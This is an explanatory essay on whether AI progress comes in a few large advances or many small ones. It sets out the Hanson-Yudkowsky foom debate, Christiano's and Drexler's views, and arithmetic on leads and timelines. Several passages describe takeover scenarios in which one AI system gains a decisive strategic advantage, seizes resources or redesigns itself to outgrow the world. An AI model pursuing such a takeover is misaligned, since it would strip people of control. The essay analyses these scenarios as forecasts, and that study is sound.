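# Is AI Progress Lumpy? Few Large Breakthroughs or Many Small Innovations

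## What lumpy progress means and why it bears on who leads

Lumpiness is the degree to which a technology's total progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. Progress is called smooth when small improvements account for most of it. The word "lumpy" entered discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the economist Robin Hanson, who expects AI to resemble most other technologies, with many small innovations spreading the gains across many teams. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks a few deep advances could put one team or one AI system far ahead of the rest of the world. The two debated this on a shared blog in 2008, and researchers still disagree about it.

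Bergal (2019), reporting on a conversation with Hanson for the research group AI Impacts, contrasted a few big improvements with "a slow and steady trickle of progress". Most real cases lie somewhere in between, and nobody has fixed the point at which progress starts to count as lumpy. The entry *Lumpiness* on Issa Rice's wiki notes that almost every distribution of innovations is uneven, which makes it unclear how uneven one must be to count. Large and small advances may also depend on each other. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, modelled the advance of scientific and technological frontiers as a mixture of radical resets, which change what is achievable, and incremental refinements, which build on the current frontier. Their data include 385 AI tasks and 10,439 algorithms, and they conclude that the interplay of the two drives progress. On that view,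 the useful question is how much each contributes to the total, and answering it requires a unit of measurement.

### Measuring the size of an advance

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters a little at a time until the network performs well on a large body of examples. A language model first goes through pretraining, the broadest stage, in which it learns to predict text. Later stages teach it skills such as following instructions or using a web browser. A network's design determines how information flows through it. The two language designs that matter most here are the LSTM, which reads a text in order and keeps a running memory, and the transformer, which relates all the words of a passage to one another directly. Google researchers published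 the transformer in 2017, and it has replaced the LSTM in most language models.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training text. Models generally improve with more training compute, so a convenient way to measure other kinds of improvement is by how much extra compute would produce the same gain.

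Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) set out the method in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Researchers start with a model trained the old way with compute C. They add the innovation, keep C the same, and record the new, higher performance. Then they estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to perform equally well. The ratio C′/C is the innovation's compute-equivalent gain. For example, after 10²¹ operations, the old method might score 60% on a test and the new one 70%. If the old method would need 5 × 10²¹ operations to score 70%, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

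The gain can also describe a saving in compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given performance as having a gain of 2. But Davidson and colleagues warn that an innovation with a gain of 5 on one test need not help as much overall as five times the compute, because some innovations help only with narrow tasks, while extra compute tends to help with nearly everything.

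Gains of this kind multiply, so two innovations that each halve the compute requirement together cut it to a quarter. Researchers therefore compare gains in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition and make it possible to calculate each innovation's share of the total. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for language models by a factor of about 20,000 over nine years, and that the transformer alone accounted for a factor of about 7 (with a wide range of uncertainty, from 3.3 to 45.7). In logarithms, the transformer's share is ln 7 / ln 20,000, or about 20%, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Dividing 7 by 20,000 instead would give it less than 0.05%, an absurdly small share for a change that cut the compute needed to train every later model by a factor of seven.

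### Sizes, jumps and leads

Strictly speaking, lumpiness concerns only the sizes of advances. People who argue about lumpy AI progress often confuse size with the shape of progress over time and the distance between competitors.

The shape of progress over time depends on discontinuities. A discontinuity is a single advance that lifts some measure far above its earlier trend, and its size is how many more years the old rate of progress would have needed to reach the same level. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, until a new development took it to 800 today. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The result depends heavily on which curve the analyst fits to past data. The steamship Great Eastern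 was about 400 years ahead of trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the analyst fits a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising.

A lead is how far one team is ahead of the next, in capability or in months. A large advance gives a team a lead only while other teams lack it, so even a very large one can leave its discoverers with hardly any advantage. For example, the transformer's inventors published its design, and many developers built systems on it.

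A large idea also does not have to cause a sudden jump in performance. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that turned image recognition research towards its present methods, did not put error rates in the main competition more than ten years ahead of trend, according to AI Impacts, although the earlier trend covered only two years. Even a steady trend can come largely from one idea. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. They extrapolate that the transformer's advantage widens as training compute grows, and developers have increased compute about fourfold a year. Measured efficiency therefore rises each year, with much of the rise coming from using one invention at larger scale rather than from new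 inventions.

Small advances can also lead to a sudden jump. Rice's wiki entry describes an AI system that needs many small insights, most of which barely improve it, until the last missing piece makes the whole system work. The first atomic bomb was somewhat like this, since years of separate improvements produced no nuclear explosion until the parts were combined.

Finally, one team might pull far ahead without any large advance or jump. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, described a model in which every project innovates at its own rate and may publish its innovations or keep them private. Each project can use all the public innovations plus its own private ones. The project with the most private innovations can therefore use more than any other, even though its competitors together innovate faster. If it starts slightly ahead and keeps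 its innovations private, its lead grows. Kokotajlo uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean an advantage large enough to take over the world. He put the chance that some project would gain one at 30% or more, even if progress is continuous.

He later withdrew a central part of this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, the leader must hoard ten times as many ideas to stay a year ahead. A leader that gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources may see its stock of secrets grow a little while its lead in months shrinks dramatically. Small advances can still produce a large lead, but only if the leader does a big share of all research itself or has a long head start. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, also on Rice's wiki, lists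 discontinuity and dominance by one project in separate columns, and Kokotajlo's scenario is the only one listed with dominance and no discontinuity.

### An illustrative example with two teams

Although the three things don't always occur together, lumpiness does affect how large a lead is likely to be. The arithmetic below illustrates the size of this effect using invented numbers, not estimates of anything in the AI industry.

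A compute-equivalent gain of about 130 can come from 100 successive steps of 5%, since 1.05 multiplied by itself 100 times is 131.5. It can also come from a single step. The total is the same in both cases: the natural logarithm of 131.5 is 4.88. (The steps of 5% are equal only in logarithms. On a plain scale the hundredth would look 125 times as large as the first.)

Now let two equally able teams make discoveries at random, at a constant average rate. The number of discoveries each team makes in a given period then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent chance events, in which the variance equals the mean. With small steps, each team expects 100 discoveries. The difference between their two counts has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200, so its standard deviation is √200, or about 14 steps. Each step is worth ln 1.05, and the standard deviation of the gap in logarithms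 is

√200 × ln 1.05 ≈ 0.69,

which corresponds to a factor of about 2. Roughly two times in three, the luckier team ends up less than twice as far along as the other, while both have gained something like 130 times.

With one large step, each team makes one discovery on average. Each has a 37% chance of making none, a 37% chance of making one and a 26% chance of making two or more. The two teams have about a 31% chance of making the same number of discoveries. In the other 69% of cases, one team leads by a factor of 130 or more.

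| Discoveries each team expects | Gain from each | Typical gap between the teams | Chance that one team leads by about 130 times or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | a factor of 2 | less than 1 in 100 billion |
| 10 | 63% | a factor of 9 | about 3% |
| 1 | about 130 times | none, or 130 times and more | about 69% |

In general, for a fixed expected total, the standard deviation of the gap in logarithms shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, because good and bad luck largely cancel over a hundred small discoveries but not over one or two. The teams are equally skilled throughout, so the whole difference in the last column comes from how many steps the progress is divided into.

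These gaps can also be expressed as time. Gundlach and colleagues use a historical rate at which developers' training compute grows 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a team behind by a factor of 2 could make up the difference with about six months' growth in its own compute, while a team behind by a factor of 130 would need about three and a half years.

The example depends on strong assumptions. The teams copy nothing from each other, their luck is independent, every discovery multiplies in full with the earlier ones, and a team that has pulled ahead does not make discoveries any faster. Copying is probably the most important omission. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that if rivals can easily replicate an innovation, another laboratory catches up shortly after the breakthrough, and then even a 130-fold step gives its finder only a brief lead. Shared luck would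 also shorten leads, because two teams that read the same papers and buy the same chips will tend to reach a big idea at about the same time. But if advances speed up the search for further advances, leads could grow well beyond the figures in the table.

### What hangs on the answer

Lumpiness most directly affects how much warning people get. Bergal reports Hanson's view that if AI progress is not lumpy, we should not expect dramatic events without a lot of warning. This holds best when progress is slow as well as smooth. Smooth progress gives forecasters a trend to extrapolate, but the trend can still be so steep that governments and companies have only months to react.

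Lumpiness also bears on whether one actor could come to dominate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists two outcomes that arguably require a large discontinuity: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and a single deployment of AI mattering more than all the others. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across most mental tasks. Kokotajlo's scenario gives reason to doubt that a large discontinuity is strictly necessary, but the two-team example suggests that dominance is much easier to reach through one large private advance than through many small ones. The extreme case, which both sides of the debate call foom, is a fast, local rise in which one AI system outgrows the rest of the world.

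Whether progress is lumpy also affects what safety research should aim for. If one system is going to outgrow all others, the most valuable work is making that system's goals reliable, and its developers may get only one attempt. If many systems of similar ability develop side by side, a method that works on one of them doesn't protect people from the others unless their developers adopt it too. Hanson has made this point against researchers who focus on keeping a single system's values from drifting. He argues that in a world of many AI systems, preventing such drift would take strong global governance, which he does not expect soon. In such a world, developers can learn from each other's failures and no single system can easily overpower the rest, but safety depends on competition, law and agreements between rivals at least as much as on the design of any one system.

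## The case for many small innovations spread across many teams

Hanson agrees with many of the people who worry about AI that it could transform the economy very quickly, and he expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), he thought it possible in principle that growth rates would rise massively in the near future, but very unlikely that a single superintelligent AI would be the cause. Unlike many of those worried about AI, he thinks the change will happen in many places at once, and that no single firm or AI system will outgrow the rest.

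### From lumpiness to a large lead

Hanson rejects a scenario that he compares to the plot of a super-villain comic book. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints his description of it. A small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds a big innovation in the architecture of AI software, meaning what parts a system has and how they fit together. The improved AI helps the team find several related innovations. Within days to months, the system becomes better than the rest of the world combined at innovating or at stealing resources, and it takes over.

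He argues that to outgrow the world, such a team would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, even though the others are also trying to innovate and have far more people and money. Better software may well make it easier to write still better software, but this feedback alone does not help the team much because its competitors benefit too. The team needs something they lack, most obviously a discovery more valuable than everything they find in the meantime. A large local lead therefore requires AI progress to be unusually lumpy.

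In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson thinks AI progress probably isn't lumpy, because innovation in general isn't. For example, a graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 is not perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total improvement. He adds that citations to academic papers are about equally uneven in every field, even mathematics, and that computer science and AI look much the same to him. He admits that AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, was a lump, but he thinks it was in line with the lumps that computing had produced over the previous 70 years. If AI continues in this way, no team will find enough on its own to leave the others far behind, and the gains will spread across the world.

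Copying and trade make it more likely that innovations will be spread across many teams. Hanson told Open Philanthropy that early humans gained a decisive advantage over other species because those species could neither copy human innovations nor trade for them. Later innovators, such as the first farmers, had neighbours who could do both. During the Industrial Revolution, Europeans were better at innovating than other societies of the time, but they needed to trade with the rest of the world, so their innovations spread. An AI system could keep its innovations to itself only if it needed nobody's cooperation in any domain, which Hanson considers unlikely.

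The argument rests on a base rate, so it cannot rule out exceptions, and Hanson himself names some, including nuclear weapons. It does put the burden on those who expect AI to be an exception to give a reason specific to AI, and the better the evidence for the base rate, the heavier that burden. The passage from *Age of Em* lists fifteen reasons against a local explosion in one sentence, including that a few geniuses do not produce most research progress and that better hardware seems to drive better algorithms. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites support much weaker claims than the ones he makes. Muehlhauser, who regards Hanson as one of the best-informed critics of the scenario, agreed.

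### Why the pieces might be small

Hanson also argues that innovations tend to be small because big ideas usually need many small ones to make them work. The big idea may come all at once, but the improvements it needs take years, so performance rises gradually even when one idea accounts for much of the gain.

Hanson regards intelligence as the ability to do many different mental tasks, and he thinks minds do them by combining many tools, none of them fully general. He told AI Impacts that in industry, at school and at work, most of the value of tools lies in the more specific ones. Computer science already has some simple tools that are far better than any human, such as methods for sorting lists. But most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and programmers often find the complexity harder to manage than the choice of tools. The more parts a system has, the less it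 gains from improving one of them. For example, if a job passes through 100 modules that each take the same time, making one module ten times faster shortens the job by only 0.9%.

Hanson sees the same pattern among firms. Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but they were small relative to the world economy, and no firm has outcompeted every other firm in every industry. He expects an insight in one area of intelligence to be similarly limited.

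Hanson also thinks that the detailed content of a system matters more than its design. A program with 100,000 lines of code may spend 90% of its time running 100 of them. If a brain worked like this, those 100 lines would fill 90% of its volume, because a brain runs its parts in parallel. A scientist who understood them might seem to understand almost the whole brain, but would still lack the other 99,900 lines, which handle rare situations and which the system needs in order to work. This is partly why Hanson doubted in 2019 that machines had reached even the level of insects. A cockroach has to manage a particular body among real predators and parasites, and he thought no machine was close to doing that.

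Hanson explains human success in much the same way. As he reads the research, human and chimpanzee brains have nearly the same architecture, but modest improvements in watching, imitating and communicating took humans past the threshold for accumulating culture. He attributes most of human success to the knowledge that then accumulated.

These claims are testable, at least in principle. Hanson, who was an AI researcher for many years, noticed that papers often presented a diagram of a system's architecture, although good systems seemed to be good mainly because people had put a lot of work into them. He suggested that researchers build systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort, then measure how much each matters. A better architecture that makes a difference of 10% is worth having but won't put anyone far ahead, whereas a difference of 10 or 100 times could suddenly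 put one team far ahead of the others. Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer, a factor of about 7, is close to that range, but the comparison is loose because they measured savings in training compute and Hanson was asking about the performance of whole systems.

The weakest step in Hanson's account is the inference that a complicated system requires many inventions. A system may need a great deal of detailed content without people having to invent each piece of it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy raised with him the possibility that a few insights might let an AI learn very quickly how to improve in many areas. The finished system could be extremely complicated even though a small set of learning algorithms had produced it. Hanson recognised that much of his argument depended on this point, and in 2019 he doubted that any easy learning algorithm would find what evolution had taken so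 long to find.

Language models have since provided evidence against Hanson on this point. Pretraining is a fairly simple procedure, and it has given models an enormous amount of detailed knowledge about law, chemistry, programming and much else that nobody wrote in by hand. Hanson was right that content matters a great deal, but a team can now acquire much of it by buying compute and collecting data, without making thousands of separate inventions. This doesn't settle whether improvements to training methods come from a few large advances or many small ones.

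### From lumpiness to timing

Hanson also uses lumpiness to judge when human-level AI might arrive. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If AI needs one big discovery that is equally likely to come in any year, there is a 0.5% chance that it comes next year, which Hanson thinks would be high enough to justify preparing now. If AI needs many small discoveries, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and an early surprise becomes very unlikely.

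The mathematics resembles that of the two-team example. If human-level AI takes *n* discoveries, which come one after another at random and at a constant average rate, the standard deviation of the total wait is the average wait divided by √*n*. For an average wait of 200 years, this gives:

| Discoveries needed | Standard deviation of the wait | Chance of arrival within five years |
|---|---|---|
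| 1 | 200 years | 2.5% |
| 2 | 141 years | 0.12% |
| 4 | 100 years | about 4 in a million |
| 100 | 20 years | practically zero |

The last row matches Hanson's remark to AI Impacts that, without much lumpiness, the wait might be 10% longer or shorter than expected. Even needing two discoveries instead of one cuts the chance of arrival within five years by a factor of about 20.

To use this reasoning, a forecaster has to know roughly how far off the goal is. Hanson relied on researchers with long experience of particular problems, who he thought could judge how much remained unsolved. If decades of work had brought the field only halfway, it was very unlikely to cover the other half in five years. In 2012 he had used AI researchers' estimates of past progress in their own areas to calculate that, at the current rate, human-level AI was at least a century away. In 2019 he still expected it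 to take at least a century, and perhaps several.

That estimate now looks too long. If the path took 100 years or more, the seven years from 2019 to 2026 should have covered no more than about 7% of the remaining distance. There is no agreed unit for that distance, but 7% seems too low. In 2019 the best language models could write a few passable paragraphs. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that by 2026, AI systems could often complete very large software engineering projects if the results were easy to check, although the projects they could complete with 90% reliability were much smaller.

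Hanson's mistake about timing is weaker evidence about lumpiness. Smooth progress removes uncertainty due to luck, but not uncertainty about how much work remains or how fast people will do it. If the 100 discoveries in the table come ten times faster than expected, the wait is about 20 years, give or take two. Hanson said that his extrapolation applied only while the field kept similar problems, tools, people and incentives, and the rapid growth in training compute since then has changed several of these. One can therefore reject his century-long timeline and still believe that most gains come in small pieces, but smoothness alone is no longer a good reason to expect a long wait.

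### Drexler's AI services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler has a separate argument for expecting AI to be spread out. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing set of services, each of which performs a bounded task for a user or another system, such as translating a text or recognising speech. In this model, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, general intelligence is what the whole set can do together, provided it includes the service of developing new services. Hanson notes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) that Drexler's argument is about the lumpiness of tasks, while his own is about the lumpiness of innovations. Even a very large innovation might go into many separate services instead of one powerful mind.

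Drexler expects this division partly because developing an AI system and using one are different jobs. An online translator does not need the ability to do AI research, and developers can test it more thoroughly if it stays the same after release. He also describes how AI could speed up its own development without any system improving itself. As AI advances, it gradually automates human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. Specialised tools search for better network designs or training methods, people combine the results, and each improvement speeds up later research. Progress could become extremely fast, but it would be spread across many tools, often from different firms.

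Critics replied that broad systems would work better. Hanson quotes Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, who argued that deep learning had repeatedly favoured end-to-end training, in which one network learns a whole task from input to output, over systems that people had divided into parts. This had already happened in computer vision and language, and Shah thought robotics was following. He expected services to come first, because structured systems need less compute, but thought a single unified agent would later outperform them at most tasks. Other critics added that many complex tasks do not divide neatly, and that merging services that need similar abilities would be more efficient.

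Hanson's argument in *How Lumpy AI Services?* draws on the economics of firms. A firm usually gains from doing a task itself only when the task needs close coordination with its main work, or when it is hard to write a good contract with a supplier. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, contrary to Marx and Engels's expectation that capitalism would produce a few giant firms that ran everything. Hanson expects similar trade-offs to limit the size of AI systems. He also thought that machine learning systems had more structure than people claimed, and that systems with a broader scope would need a lot more of it.

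The critics have largely proved right about how developers build AI. Instead of training separate systems to translate, summarise and write code, developers train one large general-purpose language model and adapt it cheaply to each job. Drexler has since acknowledged that he had expected more specialised systems. This shift affects how lumpy progress is because it changes how costs are spread over tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $1 billion to automate each of 100 tasks separately. Companies will start with the most profitable tasks and work down the list over many years. Now suppose that a general model costs $90 billion and that adapting it to each task costs another $100 million. The total is $100 billion in both cases, but with the general model nobody can automate anything until someone has spent the $90 billion, and then all 100 tasks become cheap to automate at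 once. In practice the lump is smaller, because models have become general gradually, with each generation useful for more tasks than the last.

A general model also weakens Hanson's comparison with firms. Google's advances in search did not make it better at producing steel, but an improvement to a general model can help with programming, translation and legal work at once. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists this trend among the important questions Drexler says little about.

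Drexler's model has been more accurate about how people use AI. In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he observes that systems with several components have become dominant, with different models filling different roles and other software coordinating them. But if most of those components are versions of a few companies' models, those companies still hold the power to improve them, even when the work is divided among thousands of services.

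### Christiano's crowded field

In *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) reaches a similar forecast by thinking about competition. He argues that it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself, so if many people are trying to build a valuable technology, one of them will build the slightly worse version first. He therefore expects a somewhat weaker AI system to come before any incredibly powerful one. The weaker system would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the more powerful system would bring. The more powerful system would then have to compete in that transformed world, where its advantage would be much smaller than it would be today.

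*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Christiano's forecast in terms of world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double within four years before it first doubles within one, so annual growth would rise from roughly 3% to 19% on the way to 100%. He calls this a slow takeoff, though it is slow only compared with foom. He has put the chance that a one-year doubling comes first at about 30%.

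Unlike Hanson's argument, Christiano's does not require innovations to be small. A radically new technology usually starts out worse than the one it will replace, as the first cars and digital computers did. People notice its promise, invest in it and improve it, so its progress is visible before it overtakes the old technology. A large innovation can therefore produce continuous progress. This makes the argument stronger against discontinuities than against large leads, and faster growth increases the advantage from any given head start. A country whose economy is six months ahead of an otherwise identical rival has 1.4% more output if output doubles every 25 years, but 41% more if it doubles every year.

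Critics object that whether a field is crowded depends on how one draws its boundaries. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but flight in general was fairly crowded if one includes balloons and airships. A startup that overtakes much larger companies may have been the only one working on its particular problem. If a small group built transformative AI with some unfamiliar method, a defender of Christiano could always say afterwards that few people had been working on that method. If the boundary can be moved after the event, the argument predicts very little.

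One reply is that progress should be measured across a field as broad as the outcome in question. Progress in narrow fields comes in jumps, but these average out across a wider field, and a project that rivals the rest of the world has to be compared with the world economy. The most successful startups become worth billions of dollars within a few years, while world output is more than $100 trillion a year. Christiano accepts that small groups sometimes leap past everyone else, but thinks this accounts for a small share of progress.

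The reply works well if economic output is the right measure, but less well if a narrow advance can have effects far out of proportion to its budget. The first atomic bombs might count as a modest step when averaged over all military technology, yet they had an enormous effect on warfare. The strength of the reply therefore depends on where the decisive advances in AI come from. Thousands of well-funded researchers are already improving today's language models, so that field is crowded by almost any definition. If the decisive advances come instead from a method nobody has thought of yet, Christiano's argument depends on many researchers starting to work on it before it becomes powerful.

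## The case for a few large advances held by one team

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that AI needed insights the field did not yet have, and that whoever found them would keep most of the benefit. He made this case mainly in a long series of blog posts arguing against Hanson late that year. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011.

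Yudkowsky called a rise "fast" if it lasted weeks or hours instead of years or decades. He thought an AI that had gone through such a rise could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He noted that most critics objected to the speed, but Hanson objected to the claim that the rise would be local.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about much of the theory. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead when several firms develop a new product. These factors include how much the firms learn about each other's work, whether they share standards, and whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added a few factors, such as how differently the competitors design their products. But they disagreed about how AI would score on these factors.

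### Insight and design

Yudkowsky expected a few crucial choices because of how he understood insight. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. He imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to things, then the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually these special cases cover so much of what the creatures encounter that general addition would no longer help them reproduce. A person who understands addition needs none of the special cases. If intelligence is like this, a field could collect special cases for decades before one team finds the general rule. Yudkowsky thought that programmers with insights into intelligence "may acquire discontinuous advantages over others who lack those insights".

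A single insight does not produce an ever-growing lead. As Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody can repeat the steps that led Newton to calculus and get a calculus twice as powerful. He attributed continued growth mostly to AI systems that redesign themselves, and partly to spare hardware. His *Hard Takeoff* (2008) observes that computers became extremely fast before anyone knew how to make them think, so the right idea might have a huge effect at once. Ancestral human brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while an AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware helps so much, developers will already be using a lot of it by then. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could calculate the course of such a rise, and the last section of his 2013 report still calls it an open problem.

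The argument about design was sharpest over Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat believed that content was the bottleneck in AI. Hanson admired the project and said that if people overrate design, a foom that starts from a better design is less plausible. Yudkowsky thought Cyc held almost no real knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in a system with a random string to see what it could still do. He argued that the chess program Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc would keep little beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson replied that a person couldn't converse either if someone scrambled every word they heard and spoke.

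In a 1998 exchange on the Extropians mailing list, two writers drew opposite lessons from Lenat's career. One cited Lenat's conclusion that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. The other replied that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight, in his earlier program EURISKO, and failed with many small ones.

Hanson later compared minds to cities. Land around New York was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, mostly because of how the city is organised. Yet nobody expects the sudden discovery of a theory of cities to produce a city vastly better than all the others. Cities work well because people have got many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds.

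Language models support Yudkowsky's view of Cyc, since pretraining gave them the kind of knowledge that Lenat's team tried to enter by hand. They fit less well with his picture of an AI rewriting its own code. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected in 2008 that the code of a working AI would probably be small and already well optimised. The reader expected most of the mind to be learned coefficients, which the AI might be unable to understand or reorganise. This objection describes today's neural networks well.

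### Why a lead might stay local

In a chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Yudkowsky argued that other teams would not copy the leader because AI projects were too different from one another to share much. In 2008 a chess programmer could get a database of past games, but nobody sold knowledge that a new program could use directly. Even two copies of the same AI would store what they learned from seeing their first apple in different ways, and exchanging knowledge between AIs with different designs would be harder still. It was usually easier to collect the raw examples and learn everything again.

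Yudkowsky thought improvements in design would be just as hard to trade. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can adapt the change for an AI with different code. General ideas are easier to share, but an AI has to understand AI theory to use them, and he expected the rapid rise to start around the time an AI could do that. He also doubted that many specialised AIs would divide the work between them. An AI that could do biology research as well as a human would need most of the abilities behind every other human job, just as an economy that can make toasters can usually make other things too.

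Hanson's point that the rest of the world has far more people did not persuade Yudkowsky either. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees don't add up to one human. *Hard Takeoff* suggests that, similarly, a thousand scientists who talk to each other may be no match for a single mind that has read everything they have read and can connect it directly.

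Even if AI systems cannot exchange improvements, their developers can read about an idea and reimplement it, which weakens the argument about sharing. Yudkowsky also made his conclusion conditional on projects continuing to use incompatible designs, but most leading developers now use some form of transformer.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence that small design changes can matter enormously comes from human evolution. By his figures, chimpanzees share 95% of our DNA, and their brains have much the same overall anatomy as ours. Yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. *Hard Takeoff* suggests that general intelligence may have a threshold, like a machine that "becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

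He called this only a light suggestion. A few million years is long enough for many changes to build on one another. Evolution also cannot literally have added a missing gear to an otherwise finished machine, because every earlier version had to work. Perhaps the crucial change was in motivation, such as greater curiosity. If so, programmers could give an AI that motivation early, and its development would show no comparable jump.

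Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) uses the same history to argue that gains can stay with whoever makes them. In its imaginary dialogue, set before humans had achieved much, a sceptic argues that chimpanzees will trade ideas 95% as well as humans and so will share in the benefits. His opponent replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee can offer in return is worth. But Hanson's point about copying applies here, because rival AI developers can copy one another in a way that other species could not copy early humans. The comparison is therefore better evidence for large advances than for lasting leads.

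Christiano doubts that the evolution of humans from apes is good evidence even for large advances. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) quotes his argument that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science. He accepts that if it had been, the human case would suggest that tripling an AI's compute and making a few adjustments could radically increase its power. But chimpanzees get little benefit from the abilities that make humans so successful, so it is not surprising that simple changes would have greatly improved those abilities.

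Suppose that ten simple changes to a chimpanzee brain would each double its ability to do science. Natural selection would not favour them for that ability while chimpanzees do no science. If another pressure, such as competition within the group, then begins to favour all ten, they may arrive in quick succession and raise scientific ability about a thousandfold. Engineers who wanted a machine that could do science would adopt each change as soon as they found it, and would see ten separate doublings. AI Impacts similarly concludes that an agent with a chimpanzee-sized brain could probably do what humans do, only somewhat worse.

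This reply assumes that engineers are optimizing for the right objective. Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting text, so an ability that hardly helps with prediction but helps greatly with science might go unnoticed for some time. This risk is smaller now that developers also train models directly on useful tasks.

Like Hanson, other researchers explain the gap largely by culture. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, attribute human success to learning from other people, and not just to larger brains. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, adds that the gap has widened gradually since the first humans appeared, and faster in recent centuries, rather than opening soon after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. If accumulated knowledge explains most of the gap, the first advanced AI will have no comparable advantage, because its competitors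 already have language, libraries and science.

But culture can't be the whole explanation, since chimpanzees cannot pick up human culture however much they are exposed to it. Some biological change made human culture possible, and that change may have been small. AI systems might cross a similar threshold, for example if they could copy themselves and merge what the copies had learned.

Settling the question requires knowing how far individual humans surpass apes without help from culture, and whether evolution had long selected for the abilities in which they do. AI Impacts lists both as open questions, along with how particular skills depend on brain size. A large individual advantage in abilities that evolution had long favoured would support a threshold. If the difference lies mostly in learning from others, human society has already crossed the threshold that mattered. Evidence from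 AI itself would be more direct. Developers deliberately select for useful abilities, so if those abilities suddenly jumped while effort grew steadily, Christiano could not explain the jump the way he explains the human one.

### Machines that work only when complete

The missing gear is an example of a more general possibility, that some machines do almost nothing useful until all their parts are in place. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If *k* is below 1, one split leads on average to a total of

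1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) splits.

At *k* = 0.9994, the sum reaches about 1,667 before the chain dies out. At *k* = 1.0006, the sum has no limit. Fermi calculated that the 57th layer would take the reactor past *k* = 1, and it did. The reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold.

A reader objected that Fermi could use a precise theory to predict which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining, while Yudkowsky had no such theory for AI. The example shows that thresholds exist, but not that AI is near one.

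*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that flight may have arrived suddenly partly because so few people were working on it, whereas a nuclear chain reaction would have been sudden however many people worked on it. In a later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky used both cases against the idea that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. A reactor just short of the threshold produced little net power, and the Wright brothers' unsuccessful prototypes did not simply fly more slowly.

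AI Impacts doubts that such thresholds cause equally large jumps in value. If crossing one would bring enormous gains, people will spend heavily to cross it, and the cost will offset much of the benefit. Nuclear weapons brought an abrupt jump in explosive power per unit of mass, but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. Cost-effectiveness matters less in a conflict, because a weapon's high cost does not make it less dangerous to a rival that lacks it.

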